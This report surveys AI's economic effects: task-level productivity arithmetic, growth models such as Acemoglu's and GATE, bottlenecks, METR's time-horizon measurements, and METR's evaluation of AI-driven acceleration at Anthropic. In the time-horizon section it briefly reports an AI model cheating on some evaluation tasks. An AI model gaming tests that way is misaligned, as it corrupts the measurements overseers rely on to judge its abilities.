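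Britain is running its own trial of AI in breast cancer screening, with about 660,000 women. The government announced it in February 2025, according to ESMO Daily Reporter's *Will AI reshape breast cancer screening?*, and the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* gave April as the starting month. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced the first invitations in November 2026. Recruitment will take three years and follow-up another four, so the last results will arrive in about 2033. Many Swedish regions have already begun using the method, according to the lead researcher, Kristina Lång, quoted in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

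### From a faster task to a more productive company

Radiologists who read 44% fewer images do not save 44% of their working day, because they also examine patients and perform biopsies. The same is true of most jobs. Suppose a task takes 30% of an employee's day and AI makes it twice as fast. In an eight-hour day the task shrinks from 144 minutes to 72, so the employee saves 72 minutes, or 15% of the day. In general, if p is the task's share of the day and s is how many times faster it becomes, the share of the day saved is

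p × (1 − 1/s)

With p at 30%, even enormous speedups save less than a third of the day:

| Speed of the task | Time saved | Most that output can rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 15% | 18% |
| 3 times faster | 20% | 25% |
| 10 times faster | 27% | 37% |
| Instant | 30% | 43% |

The last column assumes that the employee spends all the saved time on more of the same mix of work. If the employee spends 24 minutes a day checking and correcting what the AI produced, the saving in the first row falls from 15% to 10%.

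Sometimes other people have to check the AI's work. *Researchers Studied What Happens When Workplaces Seriously Embrace AI* (Landymore) describes a University of California, Berkeley study that followed a technology company with 200 employees for eight months. Its engineers spent more time correcting AI-written code from colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 they were each still producing more, but the time spent on reviews and the number of bugs per developer had grown several times faster than their output. Neither study had a randomly chosen comparison group, so AI may not be the only cause.

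Work can also pile up at the next stage. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a software company whose technology chief told several hundred engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of code changes each engineer added to the company's software per month. Engineers can raise that number by splitting their work into smaller changes, and someone has to review every one.

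In a hypothetical team of 12, eight people each write one change a day and four people each review two, so the team finishes eight changes a day. If AI doubles the writers' speed, they write 16 changes a day, but the reviewers still approve only eight, and the queue grows by eight a day. If two writers become reviewers, six people write 12 changes and six people review 12, so output rises by 50%. But if each AI-written change also takes 50% longer to review, the team can finish at most 9.6 changes a day, a gain of 20%, however it divides the work.

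These calculations could be too pessimistic because they assume that people keep doing the same kinds of tasks. With AI, the German apprentices did tasks that their training had not covered. An employer who let them do such tasks could avoid waiting for a specialist, and a comparison of minutes per task would miss that time saving. However, the apprentices took their test at school, and an employer might still want a specialist to check the work.

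## Economic models: when wide use would change growth

AI can save an office worker an hour a day without noticeably raising national output, because people still do most of the economy's work without it. Economists estimate the national effect in two main ways. Some add up the savings task by task and often find a gain of a few percent over a decade. Others treat AI as additional workers that companies can manufacture, and find that the economy could grow by 20% a year or more.

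### Adding up savings task by task

The first method is a multiplication:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI cuts the cost of a tenth of all tasks by a fifth, the economy can produce the same output for 2% less. Daron Acemoglu applied this formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started from an estimate that AI could substantially speed up 19.9% of tasks, and judged that companies could profitably use it for 23% of those within ten years. He averaged the results of two experiments to estimate that AI would save 27% of labor costs on these tasks. Labor makes up 53.5% of their cost, and AI does not reduce the rest.

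- Tasks affected: 19.9% × 23% = 4.6%
- Cost saving: 27% × 53.5% = 14.4%
- Gain: 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

The 0.66% is the rise in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labor and capital) over ten years, or about 0.06% a year according to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*. GDP would rise somewhat more, because companies would also invest in new equipment, but by less than 2% over the decade. Acemoglu thought even 0.66% might be too high, since the experiments tested tasks that are fairly easy for AI. Including harder tasks lowered his estimate to 0.53%.

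Newer evidence can greatly raise or lower the result. In the table, labor's share of costs stays at 53.5% and the other inputs change.

| Source of the new input | Share of tasks | Labor saved on them | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's own figures | 4.6% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Work done with AI help in late 2025 | 5.7% | 27% | 0.8% |
| Time that workers say AI saves them | 5.7% | 35% | 1.1% |
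| METR's 2026 result for new participants | 5.7% | 4% | 0.1% |
| Every task that AI could speed up | 19.9% | 35% | 3.7% |
| Anthropic's estimate of time saved | 19.9% | 80% | 8.5% |

In late 2025, AI was already helping workers with a larger share of their work than Acemoglu expected for the whole decade. If workers' estimates of the time saved are right, and they spend that time producing more, the economy has already passed his ten-year forecast. But programmers in METR's study badly misjudged their own speed, and some workers use the time saved to go home earlier.

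The 19.9% estimate is also out of date. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) explains that such estimates count a task if AI could halve the time it takes without lowering quality. People and GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, rated the tasks, so the ratings reflect what seemed possible then. But actual use still falls well short of such ratings in several occupations.

The 80% figure comes from Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains*. The company had Claude read 100,000 conversations from 2025 and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI. The average was about 90 minutes. On a separate set of software tasks, Claude's estimates matched the recorded times almost as well as the developers' own. The 80% figure leaves out time people spent checking or correcting the work after the conversation ended, so the true saving is probably smaller.

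Anthropic calculated that universal use of AI within ten years would add 1.8% a year to labor productivity and 1.1% a year to total factor productivity. That is more than the estimate in the last row of the table, partly because when a task is done five times as fast, the company counted a gain of 1.61 (the natural logarithm of 5) rather than a saving of 0.8. The figure of 1.61 is right if people do so much more of a task when it becomes cheaper that total spending on it stays the same, and 0.8 is closer if they do only as much as before.

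Two months later Anthropic (2026) cut its estimate to 1.0–1.2 points a year after accounting for tasks Claude fails, and to 0.6–0.8 points after also accounting for slow tasks that hold up faster ones. Among tasks that customers sent through their own software, Claude succeeded at about 60% of those under an hour and about 45% of those over five hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. The data come from November 2025. Models that fail less often would raise the estimate.

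*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses a version of Acemoglu's formula to estimate a gain of 20% over ten years. Its main new input is a 175% average increase in worker productivity, projected for improved models from experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. Producing 2.75 times as much per hour cuts labor costs by 64%. With Acemoglu's other figures, that gives a gain of only 1.6%, so the 20% estimate must also depend on a larger share of tasks or a more generous way of counting the savings.

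In every row of the table, AI adds less than one percentage point a year to growth. The formula counts savings on work people already do, and leaves out new products, faster research and the possibility that AI becomes much more plentiful.

### Models in which AI is a workforce

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is the best-known attempt to include that last possibility. The name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, and the model simulates the world economy in a loop of three steps:

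1. Investors buy chips and data centers and pay for research into better chips and algorithms. Together these increase effective compute, which is computing capacity adjusted for better algorithms.
2. With more effective compute, developers train AI that can do a larger share of tasks, and run more copies of it as "digital workers".
3. Digital workers, people, machines and land produce output, and part of the output pays for more compute.

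Normally, a company that keeps buying machines runs out of people to operate them, so each new machine adds less. If computers can also do the operators' work, that limit weakens. The growth rate then depends on how much output people reinvest:

growth = share of output reinvested × output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

Suppose people reinvest 40% of output, each dollar of machines produces a dollar of output a year, and a fifth of the machines wear out each year. The economy would grow by 20% a year for as long as the machines needed no additional people.

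Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in GATE's standard simulation can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30%, which many economists call explosive, requires AI that can do 50–70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the model, also ran it with three obstacles added: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers never find other tasks. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the fastest growth in East Asia in the 20th century.

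The model's dates are much less believable than its prediction that growth will speed up. In the standard simulation, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The world also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, a year when Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on total capex. Adding the first two obstacles lowers investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far above anything companies have planned. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. But fast growth in GATE comes from that investment, so a model that is wrong about the spending by a factor of about 60 will also be wrong about when growth speeds up.

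Several of GATE's simplifications make growth come sooner. The model assumes that digital workers can replace people at any task without robots, that companies use each new ability immediately, and that a single planner invests on behalf of everyone. Other simplifications delay growth. For example, the model leaves out AI's effect on research outside the AI industry, which may make its growth estimates too low, according to the technical paper, *GATE* (2025).

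### The tasks AI cannot do

The two kinds of model differ most in whether the tasks AI cannot do limit the gains from the tasks it can. If AI did all of a hospital's paperwork for free, the hospital could still treat few extra patients without hiring more nurses. Economists call such limiting tasks bottlenecks or weak links.

GATE represents their strength with a single number, ρ (rho), which is negative when tasks depend on one another. Suppose AI does a share f of all tasks in unlimited quantity, and the people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks. If machines and land impose no limit of their own, output is multiplied by

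(1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1)

GATE's standard value is −0.65. The lower the value, the harder it is to make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. The last column of the table shows the case where tasks are needed in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels and one engine.

| Share of tasks AI does | ρ = −0.65 (GATE) | ρ = −2 | Fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
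| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.8 times | 2 times |
| 70% | 21 times | 6.1 times | 3.3 times |

When AI does 30% of tasks, output can rise by about 150% under GATE's assumption and by 43% under fixed proportions. The gap widens as AI does more tasks. In every column, output eventually stops rising if AI's share of tasks stays the same, however many more chips companies buy, so growth continues only while AI takes on new tasks.

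The speed of adoption matters about as much as bottlenecks. Multiplying output by 2.5 over five years means growth of 20% a year, but over 20 years it means less than 5%. Even if tasks must be done in fixed proportions, moving half of them to AI within five years would produce growth of about 15% a year. Bottlenecks alone therefore don't rule out rapid growth, and a skeptic also has to explain why the move would take decades.

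Economists haven't settled how strong the bottlenecks are. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Charles Jones, who also worked on the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, thinks weak links will prevent much of the acceleration that automation might otherwise bring. The paper also cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks, if automation advances fast enough.

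Some direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where employees use AI about as heavily as anyone. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 AI agents were working six hours for each hour of employee work. The company was producing more code per person and closing more sales per salesperson, and the same employees produced more after they adopted new tools. But human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and the whole week if the agents' output doubled again. Employees now build tools to monitor the agents instead, so the bottleneck can move, but someone has to find a way around it each time.

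### Electricity and the productivity J-curve

Factories went through a similar reorganization with electric power. Before electricity, a steam engine turned a long shaft that ran through the building, and belts connected each machine to it. Owners had to put machines close to the shaft, often on several floors, regardless of the order of the work. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly used one large motor to turn the old shaft, which saved some fuel and changed little else.

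The large gains from electricity came when factory owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up cheaper single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half by around 1920. Manufacturing productivity rose quickly in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first central power stations opened.

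Computers followed the same pattern with a shorter delay. IBM released its personal computer in 1981, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Starting in 1995, American labor productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year to nearly 3%, and it stayed high for about a decade. If AI's delay, counted from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, is as long as the computer's, productivity would rise broadly in about 2037. If it is as long as electricity's, the rise would come in about 2062. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but both dates are much later than most forecasts of when AI will be able to do the work.

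Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named part of this pattern the "productivity J-curve" in a 2021 paper. Reorganizing lowers measured productivity at first, because national accounts mostly don't count the money and staff time spent on it as investment. Later the new procedures raise output, and measured productivity is overstated because the statistics include the extra output but not the earlier investment. On a graph, the error dips and then climbs, like the letter J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure when these hidden investments in computers and software were included.

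Weak productivity growth in 2026 is therefore compatible with either large gains later or none, so the J-curve is a reason to wait for more data rather than evidence that AI works. Researchers can look for the investment itself, for instance by checking whether companies that retrain staff and redesign jobs around AI outperform similar companies that only buy subscriptions.

AI could spread faster than electric power did because a company does not have to rebuild its premises to use it. In slides published by the Bank of England, Korinek lists barriers that could slow the replacement of workers: the time needed to produce and spread the technology, unwritten knowledge, people's trust in other people, and laws. Better models can help with the unwritten knowledge by watching staff work or asking them questions, but a law that requires a doctor's signature would still apply.

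### Projections for 2030 and later

Most published projections cover the whole economy, not single industries. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's method with an adoption schedule based on earlier technologies, and projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and nearly 3% by 2055. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects estimates of how much AI would add to annual growth, including 1.5 percentage points from Goldman Sachs (2023) and 2.8 from the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023). An extra 2.8 points a year would make the economy about a third larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been.

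Korinek and colleagues' scenarios come closest to forecasting how much work AI will do by 2030. In their model, AI takes over only cognitive work, and displaced workers look for jobs in other occupations. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the results for the two milder scenarios. The figures for the extreme scenario depend on AI both outperforming people at almost all cognitive work and spreading quickly.

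| Scenario | AI's work in 2030 | Economic result in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% of all tasks | GDP 1.6% higher than without AI |
| Substantial | 12% of all tasks | GDP 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | Almost half of today's cognitive work | GDP growing by 15% a year, 11.9% unemployment |

In Anthropic's mildest scenario, the gain in 2030 is about the same as the one the Penn Wharton model projects for 2035. Anthropic sells AI, and its economists attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the mildest one is not a lower limit. The model also leaves out recessions and financial crises. Its 4% figure must measure something slightly different from the late 2025 survey in which workers reported AI help with 5.7% of their work, because the survey figure is already higher.

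In the substantial scenario, GDP rises by about 0.7% for each percent of tasks that AI does, compared with 0.4% in the modest one, mainly because AI replaces workers on those tasks instead of assisting them. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), AI in this scenario could do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but companies would not yet use it for all of that work. Wages stall for knowledge workers and rise for everyone else.

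A simple extrapolation from workers' reports gives similar results. These reports suggest that AI saved 2.16% of all American working hours in early 2026. If that share keeps rising by as many percentage points each year as it did from 2025 to 2026, it will reach 4.3% in early 2030. If it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will reach 6.8%.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts on average gave AI a 70% chance of being at least as important by 2040 as a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave about 66%. Their typical estimate of AI's importance had risen since the summer of 2025, when more of them compared AI with a technology of the decade, such as credit cards.

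Many people who use AI at work expect much faster change. In a June 2026 survey of 9,700 Claude users, more than 35% thought AI would be able to do most of their work within a year, according to Business Standard's *35% of Claude users see AI doing most of their work*. Claude users are not typical workers, and they were judging what AI could do rather than what their employers would let it do.

### What holds each industry back

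Industries face different obstacles, so AI will probably change software companies years before it changes building sites.

| Industry | Where AI already saves time | What delays larger gains |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Writing and rewriting code | Reviewing code and deciding what to build |
| Customer service | Answering routine questions | Unusual cases, and mistakes that reach customers at once |
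| Finance | Invoices, memos, analysis of accounts | Privacy rules, liability, and decisions a lender must explain |
| Health care | Paperwork, second readings of scans | Clinical trials, regulation, care given in person |
| Manufacturing | Marketing, planning, finding faults | Costly machines that last for decades |
| Construction, cleaning, personal care | Quotes and schedules | Robots that can do the work |

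Claude estimated for Anthropic that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and 15% analyzing and rewriting programs. If AI cut the time for both by 80%, programmers would save about 30% of their week and could produce at most 44% more. To gain more, a company would have to speed up testing, meetings and documentation too. Software still has an advantage over other industries because a computer can run a program and check much of the result.

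Finance has plenty of work that suits AI. Anthropic estimated that AI saved 80% of the time on financial analysts' tasks and 87% on invoices, memos and similar documents. Lending is harder to automate. US lenders must tell applicants the main reasons for refusing them credit, so they can't rely on a model whose decisions nobody can explain.

The same estimates put the time saved at 90% for health care assistance tasks but only 20% for checking diagnostic images, because experts already read images quickly. The Swedish breast cancer trial saved far more time by dropping the second radiologist for low-risk women rather than speeding up each reading, and that change in procedure needed a large trial. Hospitals have reason to be careful. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis,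 a life-threatening reaction to infection, that had looked accurate in its developer's tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms.

Automating physical work requires robots as well as software, and factories would need years to make enough of them. If manufacturers built a million capable robots a year, and each did the work of two people, they could take over two million jobs a year, a little over 1% of American employment. The robots would also have to cost less than the workers they replaced, and customers would have to accept them in their homes.

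### Do institutions set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that human and organizational change will limit the speed of AI's effects more than the technology will. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They also announce a new research organization, STABL, to study the obstacles between AI's improvement and that transformation.

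The main example Kapoor and colleagues give is medicine. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues criticize people who think a superintelligent AI would remove these obstacles, and also people who point to the obstacles without looking for ways around them. They want to know whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing and how regulators could work differently. The length of the delay therefore depends partly on policy, and a country that reformed its trials could see the benefits years before one that did not.

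They also doubt that AI is as close to replacing researchers as test results suggest. AI has improved rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to check, but they see a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models, and one round can't show how long the gap will last.

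oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replies to the 2025 essay that AI may be very unlike the technologies of the past. A stronger reply is that AI doesn't need existing institutions to change if new companies can grow up beside them. Korinek's slides sketch two parallel economies, one of people and one of AI. Suppose the AI economy starts at 1% of total output and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 2%. Total growth is 3% in the first year and 15% in the fifth, although no hospital, court or school has changed at all. A company staffed mostly by AI agents has no old procedures to redesign, and could take customers from companies that do.

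But somebody has to buy what the AI economy makes. If AI makes legal drafting 100 times cheaper and clients want only five times as many contracts, spending on drafting falls by 95%, and the AI economy's share of output shrinks instead of doubling. The AI economy could avoid this by selling things that people want in almost unlimited amounts, or by buying much of its own output, as when AI companies use AI to design chips and models. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, which shows how fast a company organized around AI can grow, but it still equals only about 0.2% of American GDP. Much of that revenue comes from ordinary companies that decide how quickly to change.

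## Trends in AI capability, and a measurement inside Anthropic

Economic models of AI depend on when it will be able to do a given share of people's work, a date economists mostly have to assume. METR, which ran the trials with programmers, has made the best-known measurement of how fast that date is approaching. Its researchers estimate an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

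### How METR measures a time horizon

Companies and researchers usually compare AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Models soon answer nearly all the questions correctly, and researchers then write a harder benchmark whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR got around this by using human working time as a common scale for easy and hard tests. METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and describes the current version, which has five steps, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

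1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. Each task stands alone, and a computer can check whether the answer is right.
2. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that a few very slow people affect less than an ordinary one. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.
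3. It gives an AI model the same instructions, along with software tools, and runs it six times on each task. Staff review suspicious runs for cheating.
4. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates the length of a task to the model's chance of success.
5. It finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

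where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and a k of 0.6. It would succeed on 92% of ten-minute tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 40-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore only a tenth of its 50% horizon. If k were 1, the 80% horizon would be two and a half hours.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. A model's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean it has an even chance on every two-hour task. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

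### Doubling times and the latest measurements

METR's first study found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In an update, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table gives the doubling time for each set of tasks, with 95% confidence intervals where METR published them.

| Models released | Original tasks | Expanded tasks | Growth per year, expanded tasks |
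|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The trend since 2024 is the steepest but is based on the fewest models. The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of progress. Changing the task set, with no change to the models, raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which made progress look faster.

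The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in the next table comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the other figures come from METR's update.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
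| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The last interval is very wide because Opus 4.6 could do most of the tasks, so a handful of long ones determined the result. METR now warns that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks when METR tested it in June 2026. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these measurements robust.

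### Extrapolating to a month of work

A person working full time puts in about 167 hours a month, and forecasters often ask when AI will reach that horizon. The calculation needs a starting point and a doubling time. If the best model had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in March 2026, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 / 3.1) = 5.75

| Doubling time | Time needed | 80% horizon reaches one month |
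|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 17 months | August 2027 |
| Four months | 23 months | Early 2028 |
| Seven months (trend since 2019) | 40 months | Mid-2029 |

The starting point matters less than the doubling time. Starting from four hours instead of 3.1 would bring the last two dates forward by only two or three months. But the starting point can matter a lot when it is less certain. If the 50% horizon doubled every four months from that of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it would have reached a month in July 2026 starting from the top of the confidence interval, but would not reach a month until October 2027 starting from the bottom.

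In a similar calculation in 2025, METR's researchers used the easier 50% standard and expected a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). If the four-month doubling continues, models will reach a one-month horizon at the harder 80% standard before late 2028.

The recent pace of progress might not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, argues that the pace came largely from companies spending more on reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. A company that raises this stage's share of its training compute from 1% to 50% increases its reinforcement learning compute fiftyfold even if total compute stays the same, but it can't do that twice. The analysis forecast slower progress from 2026 or 2027.

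### Clean tasks and real work

All of these dates depend on the trend line continuing far past the tasks that METR has tested. METR (2026) pointed out that none of the 228 tasks in its set takes longer than 30 hours, and its staff had timed people on only five of the 31 longest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues later added much longer tasks and some that require judgment in a November update.

 

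In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on skills that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of the judgment tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and the METR staff who scored them found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The models kept improving quickly on work that a computer can check.

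METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not let AI replace people who work eight-hour days. Its test tasks cover only a few technical fields. They resemble what a new employee or freelancer could do without knowing the project, and someone who knows it well would often need much less time. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. The AI's success rate dropped substantially when METR's researchers judged its work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

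OpenAI has published success rates on its own researchers' tasks, which are closer to ordinary work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to each pair of figures gives rough horizons:

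| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 50 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, within the range of METR's trends, but the 80% horizon hardly grew. Two points are very few to fit a curve to, and the 80% figures lie far from both. Still, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimated a similar 80% horizon of 16 minutes from OpenAI's more detailed data, and about nine minutes from Google's. Forecasters who extrapolate from benchmarks would have expected 80% horizons 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

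A gap of 33 times equals about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant and the doubling time were four months, AI would reach a month of real work about 20 months later than the benchmark trend implies, in late 2029 instead of early 2028. With a seven-month doubling time, the delay would be about 35 months, from mid-2029 to mid-2032. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would delay these dates further. However, staff at OpenAI and Google give AI many ambiguous or impossible tasks, and Naam's adjustment for this at OpenAI is uncertain.

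Nobody has established how long a horizon would amount to automation, either. A month is a convenient choice, but a week or a year would be as reasonable. An 80% success rate may also be too low for work that nobody checks. An AI with an 80% chance of success on each of ten consecutive tasks would complete all ten without a mistake only 11% of the time. A programmer who can test the code and try again may accept much less than 80%, while a hospital would want far more.

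### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Besides time horizons, another measure of progress is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150. Naam reports that, among the models METR tested, an extra five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the 80% time horizon, so this 20-point difference would correspond to about four doublings.

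Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index of machine learning problems called WeirdML V2. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. They checked each curve's predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. This is a better test than finding the best overall fit, because a flexible curve can match the past closely and still predict badly.

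Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. The curve that predicted best consisted of two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024 and work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models started with a jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well, so the test can't distinguish a single change of pace from continuing acceleration. The difference matters for forecasts because projecting next year's progress from this year's works on a straight line but always underestimates progress on a hyperbola, which keeps getting steeper.

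WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in training. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in its trend would be hard to detect. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics tasks, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best.

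A high ECI score does not guarantee good results at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public benchmarks lag behind the models that AI companies use internally, and outsiders can't see how much those models help to build the next ones. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, Anthropic let METR investigate whether the company's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

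Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms, staff numbers, counts of the code its teams wrote, and internal survey results. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR's findings at length. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

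The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about two years of progress in one, or 18 to 34 months' worth across that interval. Anthropic published an earlier estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October.

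Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

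If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from the old rate of progress to 1.9 times that rate, it contributes 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.18 times the old rate, so AI makes its progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This helps to explain an apparent conflict with the company's August risk report, in which, as Benzinga (2026) reported, Anthropic did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR nevertheless concluded that the public version of that report understated the acceleration.

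Some of the increase could also be a return to normal after unusually slow progress at Anthropic from 2023 to 2025, which METR thinks possible. Naam argues that much of the change was Anthropic catching up with its competitors. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the increase. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a research company can also spend more on staff, data and computers for experiments.

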